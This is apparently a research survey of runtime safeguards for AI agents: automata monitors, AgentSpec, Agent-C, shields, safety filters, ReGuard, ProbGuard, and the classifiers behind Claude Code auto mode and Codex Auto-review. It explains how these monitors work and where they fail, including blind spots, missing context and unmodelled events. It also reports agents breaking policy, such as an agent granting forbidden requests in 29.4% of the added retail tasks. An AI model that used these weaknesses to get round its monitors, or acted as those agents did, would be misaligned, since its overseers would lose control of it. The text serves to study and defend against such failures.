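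The theorem's other condition, recognising good prefixes, depends on the gate's memory. A fixed number of modes is enough for the rule about copies, but not for a daily limit c on transfers to each recipient. Ray's automata enforce that limit by keeping a counter for every recipient and day, and they allow a transfer of v only if the amount already spent plus v is at most c. The rule stays one line long however many recipients there are.

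Rules that use more memory are harder to analyse. An engineer would want to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since rules that never do are probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can check this in general once the rules can raise, lower and test for zero two counters. In a narrower language, where counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers, a program can check it using memory that grows moderately with the length of the rules. That language can still express spending limits and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access".

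Ray acknowledges that much of this mathematics is classical, and the enforcement theorem is supported only by proof. The theorem also takes the basic facts as given, but a gate usually has to rely on a fallible judge to determine, for instance, whether an email contains personal data.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules for LLM agents. Each rule names a triggering event, a list of checks and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user to approve. The rule responds only if every check is true, so a transfer to a family member goes ahead without asking the user.

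AgentSpec can respond by stopping the task, asking the user, carrying out a predefined action, or having the language model reconsider its plan. The checks are small programs that can read the user's request and the run so far. A server owner could therefore set the trigger to "delete logs", have the check search the run for a backup since the last deletion, and choose "stop" as the response if there isn't one. This rule would give the same results as the automaton.

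Wang and colleagues tested the system themselves by giving a coding agent 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 25 categories of dangerous code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and handwritten rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The researchers report a figure above 90%, which can be reached by leaving out two categories where the rules flagged nothing and the agent's programs, on inspection, didn't contain the flaw in question. Most of the other misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, a category where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. Acting as the user, the researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

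They also tested an agent that controls a robot arm, using household tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. Without rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, but with rules it completed none in any of the ten categories. The rules also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. With rules, the Apollo driving software complied in every run of eight scenarios taken from earlier traffic-law violations. Evaluating the checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task, though a check takes longer if it has to wait for an answer from a person or a language model.

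These results are good, but the researchers developed the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks they tested. The tests therefore don't show how well the rules would work against hazards that nobody had described.

### Agent-C: solving the rules while the model writes

An AgentSpec rule is only as reliable as the small programs that make up its checks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system built to give firmer guarantees for rules about the order of actions. In one example, an online shop's agent may open a customer's order only after it has successfully looked up the customer's identity, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The run may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C gets this from the shop's records through a read-only function.

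When the language model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into one logical formula. It then uses Z3, a logic solver, to check whether the formula can be true, meaning that some continuation would leave the whole run compliant. If no such continuation exists, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it and has the model write another.

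With an open-weight model, whose internals are available, Agent-C can rewind to the start of the faulty call. With a commercial model behind a web service, it has to resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, it replaces the call with an error message, and the agent continues from there. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the run compliant with the rules.

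The solver works only from the record and the rules. It has no description of what the tools do, so it may accept a continuation that the tools could never carry out. Agent-C therefore has the same limit as the server's automaton with 1 unit free.

Agent-C also accepts "after" rules, such as one requiring an agent that opens a file to close it later. This rule has the same form as the payment rule, and opening a file doesn't break it, because the solver can find a continuation in which the agent closes the file. A violation can occur only when the agent tries to finish. If the file is still open then, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error. It therefore reports violations of this rule but doesn't prevent them, as one would expect from Ray's theorem.

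The developers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy.

| Agent, ordinary retail tasks | Runs that kept the policy | Successes |
|---|---|---|
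| Qwen3-32B, no rules | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no rules | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the strongest commercial models at the time. On the added retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the customer the forbidden result in 29.4% of cases without rules and in none with Agent-C.

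Agent-C followed the policy in all runs, as expected from the proof if the formal rules match the policy document. The rise in success rates is more informative, since extra rules might have lowered them. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because an agent that finishes a task in a forbidden way gets no credit. But having an action refused can also lead the model to complete a step it had skipped, such as identifying the customer. The rules also made the agent slower. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without rules.

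AgentSpec did worse here than in its developers' own tests. Across three Qwen3 models and both settings, agents using AgentSpec followed the policy in 65% to 86% of ordinary runs, compared with 23% to 38% for agents without rules. Kamath and colleagues, who were promoting a competing system, Agent-C, wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. They argue that AgentSpec cannot express rules about a tool's internal state, but its checks can be arbitrary programs, so some of the shortfall may come from how they wrote the rules. Agent-C also did not outperform AgentSpec everywhere, as Qwen3-32B succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec on the airline tasks (38.7% against 35.8%).

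### Rules in unforeseen states

The permission table has no row for a server with 4 units free, but the automaton for copies needs no change because it doesn't depend on free space. It gives the right verdict for a disk of any size and a run of any length. Ray's transfer limit also applies to recipients who didn't exist when the rule was written. A short rule can cover infinitely many states, including many that nobody considered, if its terms still apply in them.

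A new tool for compressing logs is a harder case, because the automaton has no column for it. Ray's narrower language treats any case the rules leave out as a violation, so the gate blocks the tool, while AgentSpec lets a tool run freely if it triggers no rule. As with a table, the designers must choose between default-deny and default-allow, but here they may do so without noticing when they pick a language.

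Terms can also be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and a few examples. A rule to protect sensitive files recognised only the files named in the examples. Another, against heating unsuitable objects on a stove, let through a kettle full of wine. A rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, houseplants included. On the household tasks, 95.6% of what the rules blocked was really hazardous, but they caught only 71.0% of the hazards. (The paper also gives 95.6% as the share of hazards caught, which contradicts the second figure.)

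Kamath and colleagues had more success using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language. An agent did exactly as well under the translated rules as under the handwritten ones, but the policy was a single, orderly document. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of LLM agents, cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. They regard writing specifications as the field's bottleneck, though they rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

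Even a carefully written rule can rest on a false assumption. On the server, "copy made" means only that the agent has run "back up". If "delete logs" also deletes the copies, the monitor still allows it, as the permission table does. Agent-C could look up where the copies are, but only if the developers of the backup tool had supplied a function for it. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

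Sometimes the designers know which fact matters, but the monitor can't observe it. Suppose the monitor has a record that a backup ran but can't tell whether the copy is intact. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds a third automaton to the usual two to track continuations that would leave the rule's truth undefined, giving six verdicts instead of three. One of them is "unknown, but it will never be satisfied from the monitor's point of view". The server's monitor would return this verdict once the agent had deleted logs whose backup copy was unverified. The monitor could still detect a violation if the agent later deleted logs without any backup, but no later event could show that the agent had followed the rule.

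## Shields: blocking actions that lead to a dead end

When 2 units are free and the logs have not been copied, the server's permission table and its automaton both allow "continue", even though it leads to the state where every action fails. A shield blocks "continue" because it uses the transition model to compute what the agent could still do afterwards.

A dead end is a state that isn't yet a failure but from which every available action leads to one. The winning region is the set of states from which, according to the model, the agent can avoid failure forever with some choice of actions. A shield keeps the agent inside this region.

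### Computing a shield

For the server, the procedure starts with a list of all six live states and crosses out any state with no action leading to a state on the list. The first pass crosses out only (1, uncopied), because the server can back up its logs in the two other uncopied states and delete them in the three copied states.

A second pass is necessary because crossing out one state can leave another with no action that keeps the agent on the list. In (2, uncopied), "continue" is now ruled out, but "back up" is still available and leads to (1, copied). No other state has to be crossed out, so the winning region consists of five of the six live states.

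The shield permits every action that leads from one of these five states to another state in the region. It permits 10 state-action pairs, compared with 11 in the permission table, because it blocks "continue" when 2 units are free and the logs have not been copied. An agent that starts in the region therefore never reaches the table's empty row.

In general, let F be the set of failures and let Δ(s, a) be the set of states that might follow action a in state s. The calculation is

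W₀ = all states outside F,
Wₖ₊₁ = the states s in Wₖ that have an action a with Δ(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ.

The calculation stops when a pass removes no states, and the remaining set W is the winning region. Each earlier pass removes at least one state, so a model with n states needs at most n + 1 passes. The shield permits action a in state s exactly when Δ(s, a) ⊆ W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so if the model is right, an agent that starts in W always has a permitted action, stays in W and never fails. W is the largest set with this property (the greatest fixed point of the calculation), so a larger region would include states from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding failure.

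Δ(s, a) is a set because the agent doesn't control everything that happens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows and the agent must stay safe against them all. They adapted an earlier idea from Bloem's group to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Without a shield, such an agent would try dangerous actions to see what happens.

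One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In the worst case, three seconds of inflow add 6 litres and nothing flows out, which takes 93 litres to 99. A rule that checked only whether the tank was full would be triggered too late to close the valve in time.

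The state description has to include everything this calculation needs. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed. If the description records only the car's position, the shield has to store earlier positions to work out the speed.

Sometimes the agent cannot observe the whole state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the shield tracks every state consistent with what the agent has observed and done, and allows only actions that are safe from all of them. On the server, an agent that sees 2 units free but doesn't know whether the logs have been copied can safely back up the logs, because both possible states lead to (1, copied). If it waits until only 1 unit is free, no action is safe in both possible states.

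### Before or after the agent chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. With 2 units free and uncopied logs, that list contains only "back up". A post-posed shield checks the agent's proposed action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so "continue" becomes "back up". The agent can also submit a ranked list, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action.

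A post-posed shield works with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. But if an agent learns while a shield corrects its mistakes, it may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a post-posed shield has to stay in place after training. Carr and colleagues had some success phasing a shield out gradually, and report that their agents stayed safe without it. However, this experimental result doesn't guarantee that an agent will be safe without a shield.

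*MENTOR* offers both kinds of intervention for language models, which write their actions one token at a time. Its token shield changes the next-token probabilities so that the model cannot write a blocked tool name or argument, which requires access to those probabilities. Its prompt shield works with any model by blocking the finished call and returning an explanation, but the agent has to act on the explanation, and small open-weight models may have trouble doing so.

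### Simplex and safety filters

Control engineers used a similar design, the Simplex architecture, before shields existed. It pairs a high-performance controller that hasn't been fully verified with a simpler one that engineers trust. A switch gives control to the trusted controller before the system reaches a state that this controller can't handle.

Simplex needs only the states from which one particular backup controller works, not the full winning region. On the server, a controller that backs up uncopied logs and deletes copied ones works from all five winning states. A controller that made two backups before each deletion would fill the disk if it started with 2 units free and uncopied logs, so a switch built around it would have to act earlier, while 3 units were free.

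Safety filters, also from control theory, combine a test of the proposed action with a fallback policy and a rule for switching to it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, base all three on a safety value function. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive when state s is some distance from failure and negative in a failure. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies π of the minimum of ℓ(sₜ) over all times t ≥ 0.

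The chosen policy is the one that keeps the largest margin from failure at the run's closest approach to it. V(s) is that margin for a run starting in state s. If V(s) is negative, the agent will eventually fail whatever it does.

For the server, let the margin be the free space in a live state and −1 in a failure. From (3, uncopied), the agent can alternate between backing up and deleting, and free space never falls below 2, so the value is 2. From (2, uncopied), its best option is to back up, which leaves 1 unit free, so the value is 1. At (1, uncopied), the margin is 1, but the value is −1 because every action leads to failure. The states with non-negative values are the five in the winning region. The values also show how much room for error the agent has, which a list of permitted actions doesn't.

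When outcomes are certain, V satisfies

V(s) = min(ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(s′)),

where s′ is the state after a. Repeatedly applying this equation to the server carries the −1 of a failure back to the dead end, much as crossing out states does.

When outcomes are uncertain, Pandya and colleagues average over the possible values of the next state, so a non-negative value no longer guarantees safety. Suppose "back up" at (2, uncopied) leads to (1, copied) nine times out of ten and to failure otherwise. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which looks safe despite the 10% chance of failure. To rule out failure, the calculation has to use the worst possible outcome, as the shield does.

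### Shields that accept some risk

If every action has some chance of failure, a strict shield blocks everything. A probabilistic shield permits an action if its risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′),

where m(s′) is the lowest probability of failure the agent could achieve from s′. The risk therefore assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this one step. If no action is below the threshold, their shield permits the least risky ones.

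Suppose every "continue" or "back up" on the server has a 10% chance of using two units instead of one. With 3 units free and the logs uncopied, "back up" has no risk, because the agent can always delete next. "Continue" has a 90% chance of leading to (2, uncopied), where the lowest risk is 10%, and a 10% chance of leading to (1, uncopied), where failure is certain. Its risk is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19%. A shield with a 10% threshold blocks "continue" here but permits it at (2, copied), where the risk is exactly 10%.

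An agent could now back up, continue whenever 2 units are free and the logs have been copied, then delete and start again. No action exceeds the threshold, but each cycle has a 9% chance of server failure. After ten cycles, the chance of at least one failure is about 61%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem affects standard probabilistic shields, which don't track the risk an agent has already taken. It also proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and never interfere with an agent that respects that limit.

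The proof uses an example equivalent to a coin toss. Heads and tails lead to different states, each with one safe action and one that certainly fails, and the agent is allowed to fail at most half the time. An agent that would take the fatal action after only one of the two results is within the limit, but one that would take it after both fails every time. After heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails, so it must either block an acceptable agent or risk allowing an unacceptable one.

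*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves that its shield is safe and allows every safe policy. The results are compatible because this shield requires more information from the agent. With each action, the agent specifies how much of its remaining risk budget to allocate to each possible next state, and the average allocation must stay within the budget. In the coin example, the agent could allocate a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails. The shield then permits the fatal action after heads but not after tails. Most existing agents can't specify such allocations and would need an extra component to do so.

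### When the transition model is wrong

The strict shield assumes a server on which each step uses exactly one unit of disk space. The agent has two units free and uncopied logs when another program starts writing to the disk, doubling the space each step uses. The shield permits only "back up", which it has certified as safe, but the backup now uses both free units, and the server fails because the disk is full.

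By then, no shield could have saved the server, since "continue" would also have filled the disk and "delete logs" would have destroyed the only records. The damage was done one step earlier, when the shield let the agent continue with 3 units free. A shield would have blocked that step if its model had allowed for a second program, even without predicting when the program would start:

| State (free space, logs) | Model: one unit per step | Model: one or two units per step |
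|---|---|---|
| 3, uncopied | continue, back up | back up |
| 2, uncopied | back up | outside the winning region |
| 1, uncopied | outside the winning region | outside the winning region |
| 3, copied | continue, back up, delete logs | continue, back up, delete logs |
| 2, copied | continue, back up, delete logs | delete logs |
| 1, copied | delete logs | delete logs |

The more cautious model reduces the winning region to four states, and its shield keeps the server safe whether or not the second program is running. But once the agent has left (3, copied), it can only alternate between backing up and deleting. It can never choose "continue" again, so the database it looks after does no further work.

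Carr and colleagues prove that if a shield only has to avoid failures, its model must include every transition that can really happen. The model's probabilities may be wrong, and including transitions that never happen can only make the shield more cautious. If a real transition is missing, there is generally no guarantee that the shield will avoid failures.

The method of Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly limits the shield's guarantee to environments that fit the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the calculation counts the game as won from then on. Without this convention, the calculation would have to defend against anything the environment might do. The formal guarantee therefore ends when the model stops fitting, whether or not anything detects the change.

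### Shields that learn while running

A shield could avoid some of the cost of a cautious model by starting with wide bounds and narrowing them as the agent gathers data. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this for a train that has to stop before a given point on the track. In the basic version, the brakes have a known strength, and the shield permits acceleration only if

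x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate, T the longest time until the next decision and e the point where it must stop. The left-hand side is where the train would end up if it accelerated until the next decision and then braked.

In the adaptive version, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller requests and θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with safe bounds on θ and φ and tightens them using noisy measurements. A train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop if the shield can safely assume braking of only 0.5 metres per second squared. If later measurements justify assuming 0.8, the distance falls to 250 metres and the shield can let the train accelerate for longer. Feng and colleagues require that tightening the bounds never makes a safe state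 unsafe.

Experts still have to supply the form of the equation, the assumptions about the unknowns and the distribution of the measurement noise. The shield can learn an unknown value in the equation but cannot detect anything the equation leaves out. Another version lets the slope of the track vary, but needs limits on how steep the track is and how quickly the slope changes from place to place.

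*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates all the transition probabilities while the agent runs. The system counts how often each action leads to each next state, turns the counts into a range of probabilities, and periodically recalculates the shield. Designers must list the states and the possible transitions between them, and the environment must not change. On the server, the system could learn how often a step uses two units if someone had listed that possibility. But if another program started after a long record of single-unit steps, estimates based on that record would be misleading.

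Learning also conflicts with shielding. At first, the system has little data and classifies almost every action as risky, so a cautious shield may stop the agent from trying actions that would turn out to be safe. In these experiments the agent therefore ignored the shield on 5% of steps and chose at random from all actions. A designer would be unlikely to allow unshielded random actions on a live database.

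The method was tested in five small simulated environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping at every step. The trained agent failed in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. In another, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the shield reduced the failure rate from 99.2% to 3.9% but also reduced the average reward from 30.35 to 8.27. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy still failed in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's risk threshold was 5%.

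The two roads take 100 steps to travel. When the shield calculated 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent failed as often as with no shield, but with 100 or more steps it never failed. Near the gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut failures from 47.1% to 1.5% but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid risky learning during the run by using data from earlier runs or a simulator. For each probability, they calculate a set of values that contains the true one with high confidence, and they make the shield safe for every value in the set. In their tests, shields built on single estimates could exceed the permitted risk. The confidence applies only to the system that produced the data, not to a program that someone installs afterwards.

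In continuous systems, a shield can also use a learned model to test whether a backup controller would still work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that predicts a region of likely states under the backup controller for each of the next several steps. The shield treats the current state as recoverable if all these regions are safe and one of them lies inside a set where the controller can keep the system safe. The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics, a model whose stated uncertainty is accurate, and errors whose distribution has no important irregularities. A disk that suddenly starts filling twice as fast would strain at least the first two assumptions.

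In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shield instead changes its rules when conditions change, weakening them only when necessary so that the agent can keep making progress. In tests on a simulated mine pump and an Atari game, agents kept to the repaired rules and earned close to the best possible reward. Whether this is safe depends on which rule is weakened. For example, if the database stops when the disk is full, the rule "free space never reaches 0" has no useful weaker version.

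### Do shields suit language-model agents?

Reinforcement-learning researchers often have a game or simulator whose rules they can write down. Even then, Pranger and Könighofer, whose software computes shields automatically, regard writing the model of the environment as the main remaining obstacle. An LLM agent with a shell or a web browser can affect far more than an agent in a game or simulator can, and much of what its commands do depends on software its designers have never seen.

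In their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that shields require knowledge of safety-relevant transitions, "an assumption LLM agent environments structurally violate". They also argue that the possible failures of such agents are too open-ended to list at design time. They propose separate layers for checking the plan against instructions and rules, checking whether the system was approved for the current environment, and controlling physical execution.

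The objection is convincing for a general-purpose agent, but not for every LLM agent. An LLM agent that can only choose among the server's three actions has the same six live states as any other program would. Whether the objection applies depends on the range of the agent's tools and surroundings, and designers can sometimes narrow both. Bensalem and colleagues consider low-level enforcement necessary but insufficient. They also list two open problems for their own system, which are estimating its probability bounds and maintaining them as conditions drift.

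Pandya and colleagues avoid writing a transition model by learning the safety value from simulated outcomes. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) that reads a text description of the situation and estimates how safe each possible output is. During training, the simulator measures the real margin after each action, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. ReGuard learns from the equation

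Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min(ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)),

where Q estimates the value of taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor that makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. When the estimate for the agent's proposed action is too low, ReGuard replaces it with an action of its own.

In the driving simulation, a vehicle had to get past obstacles by choosing at each step whether to turn and which way. ReGuard, driving by itself, reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A similar guardrail with direct access to the true state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

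ReGuard's main weakness was that it classed as safe 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. But it almost never blocked an action from which the best recovery policy could still have kept the vehicle safe.

Another driving experiment shows why looking ahead matters. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. They combined it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The combination hardly improved the agents' success rate, because the classifier usually flagged the danger after recovery had become impossible. The server's permission table has the same fault, since it detects no problem until the agent is already in the dead end. ReGuard intervened early enough to achieve the highest success rate with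 every agent tested.

The other two domains give weaker evidence. On a simulated shopping site, the agent had to reduce a cart to below $50 but could remove only five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the language model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. In the third domain, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Intervening only when necessary, it raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent advice. However, ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this tested its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to choose the right action.

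These results show that a model can learn useful lookahead from text, at least in small worlds where a simulator can identify failures. ReGuard also needs a fixed safety goal, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many domains have no simulator with reliable safety outcomes. The method does not guarantee that the learned values are right in states the simulator never produced.

*SafeMCP* (2026) applies similar lookahead to tool calls. Its learned world model predicts the state after a call and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state, SafeMCP removes tools predicted to cause irreversible harm, and it blocks calls predicted to lead directly to an unsafe state. This works much like a shield, but it relies on learned predictions instead of a known transition model.

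The best test of that replacement so far is discouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares ways of using such predictions with four language models, in digital workflows and household tasks. Giving predictions more influence over the agent's decisions didn't steadily improve safety. Using them to restrict its actions helped with some models and environments, but often made agents finish fewer tasks and cost much more to run. The predictions were unreliable for serious risks, especially further into the future, where a shield needs them to find dead ends.

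## Live risk monitors: estimating danger at the moment of action

When the server's agent proposes a call to the new log-compression tool, the permission table, the automaton and the shield all fall back on a default, because none of them covers that tool. A live risk monitor instead estimates how likely or how severe the harm would be, and blocks the call if the estimate is too high. If the monitor is a language model trained on a lot of text about compression, it will probably rate the call as harmless, since compressing a file normally loses nothing.

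That answer may be wrong, because many compression programs write the new file before they remove the old one, and with only 1 unit free they could fill the disk. A monitor that receives the command but not the amount of free space can't account for this. Unlike rule checkers and shields, a live risk monitor gives an answer even for actions and states that nobody analysed. How far to rely on that answer depends on how the monitor produces it, and existing designs do this in very different ways.

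### Classifiers that read each tool call

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because programmers can review and undo them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier unless the user has a narrow rule that allows it.

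The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. Calls it doesn't flag run immediately. If it flags a call, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second decision determines whether the call runs. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

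The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could sway the decision, and the output of its tools, which could contain misleading instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both the explanations and the tool output made the classifier worse on cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. Also removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

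This selection also removes some facts about the state. If the server's agent lists the copied logs, finds none and proposes a deletion anyway, the classifier receives both commands but not the empty list. Anthropic has since begun to supply some facts separately. The classifier now receives the code repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. When the agent is about to send code elsewhere, the classifier also receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

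The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as irreversible deletion, weakening security and changing other people's work. Auto mode therefore still depends on rules, but they are written in ordinary language, and a model decides which actions fall under them. The instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. A few categories, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are hard denials, which the user's permission cannot override. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also add their own hard denials.

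OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews a narrower set of actions. Codex runs inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach. When the agent needs something beyond those limits, it requests approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that a separate reviewer agent handles eligible requests in place of a person, while the sandbox stays the same. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Codex thus relies on fixed limits for most actions and a live estimate of risk for requests to exceed them.

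OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it gets. These self-reported figures measure convenience more than safety, since a reviewer that refused 1% of requests at random would also approve 99%. OpenAI adds that the reviewer catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", but this doesn't tell us what share of those actions it misses.

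### ProbGuard: predicting violations from past runs

A language model can't easily show where its estimate comes from. ProbGuard, from some of the researchers who developed AgentSpec, calculates its estimate from counts. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, have experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard records how often past runs moved from each state to each other state, and builds a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one:

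P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s)).

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of moves out of s, and k(s) is the number of next states that the experts consider possible. Adding 1 to each count keeps the model from treating a move as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose past runs on the server left the state (2, uncopied) 50 times. The agent backed up 45 times, continued 5 times and never deleted the logs. Three next states are possible, so the formula gives 46/53 (87%) for backing up, 6/53 (11%) for continuing and 1/53 (2%) for a failure. A backup takes the agent to (1, copied). Suppose it deleted the logs all 45 times it was there. With two possible next states, the formula gives 46/47 (98%) for another deletion. The chance of getting through both steps safely is therefore about 85%.

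ProbGuard intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would intervene at (2, uncopied). A shield counts this state as safe because the agent could back up, whereas ProbGuard's estimate includes the agent's habit of sometimes continuing. But the estimate belongs to the state, not to the action the agent is about to take. ProbGuard would therefore intervene on every visit, although on nine visits out of ten the agent was going to back up anyway. (The server also needs a limit on how far ahead the monitor looks. If every cycle carries some chance of failure, the chance of never failing is zero.)

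An intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested both on a household agent in a simulator, using 30 recorded runs per task to build each chain. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent at a 90% threshold, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks. With warnings at the same threshold, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.07% of cases and completed 47.74% of tasks. A warning only adds text to the prompt, so safety depends on the agent acting on it.

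In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. At the strictest threshold, 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but every safe run also set off an alarm. At 50%, 75% of safe runs did. Only the 30% threshold caused no false alarms. Its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with three of the seven less than a second ahead. The shortest is of no use, since the monitor needs about 100 milliseconds to compute an estimate.

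The developers also prove that, with enough runs, the learned chain's predicted probability is within a chosen distance of the true one, with a chosen confidence. For an error of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, they calculate that driving needs between 185 and 1,016 runs for a basic version of this guarantee, and that household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 for a stronger one. They used 30 runs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results. The guarantee also assumes that the abstract states contain everything relevant. If the chance of failure depends on something earlier in the run that those states leave out, more runs won't correct the estimate.

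### A cautious bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) addresses uncertainty about which theory of the world is correct. Its monitor uses many theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. The monitor starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability its theory gives to the observed data and then scaling them to add up to 1. The updated weights are the posterior.

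Suppose the server's monitor has three theories left:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that "back up" at (2, uncopied) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every step uses one unit | 0.90 | 0% |
| Half of all steps use two units | 0.08 | 50% |
| "Delete logs" also deletes the copies | 0.02 | 0% |

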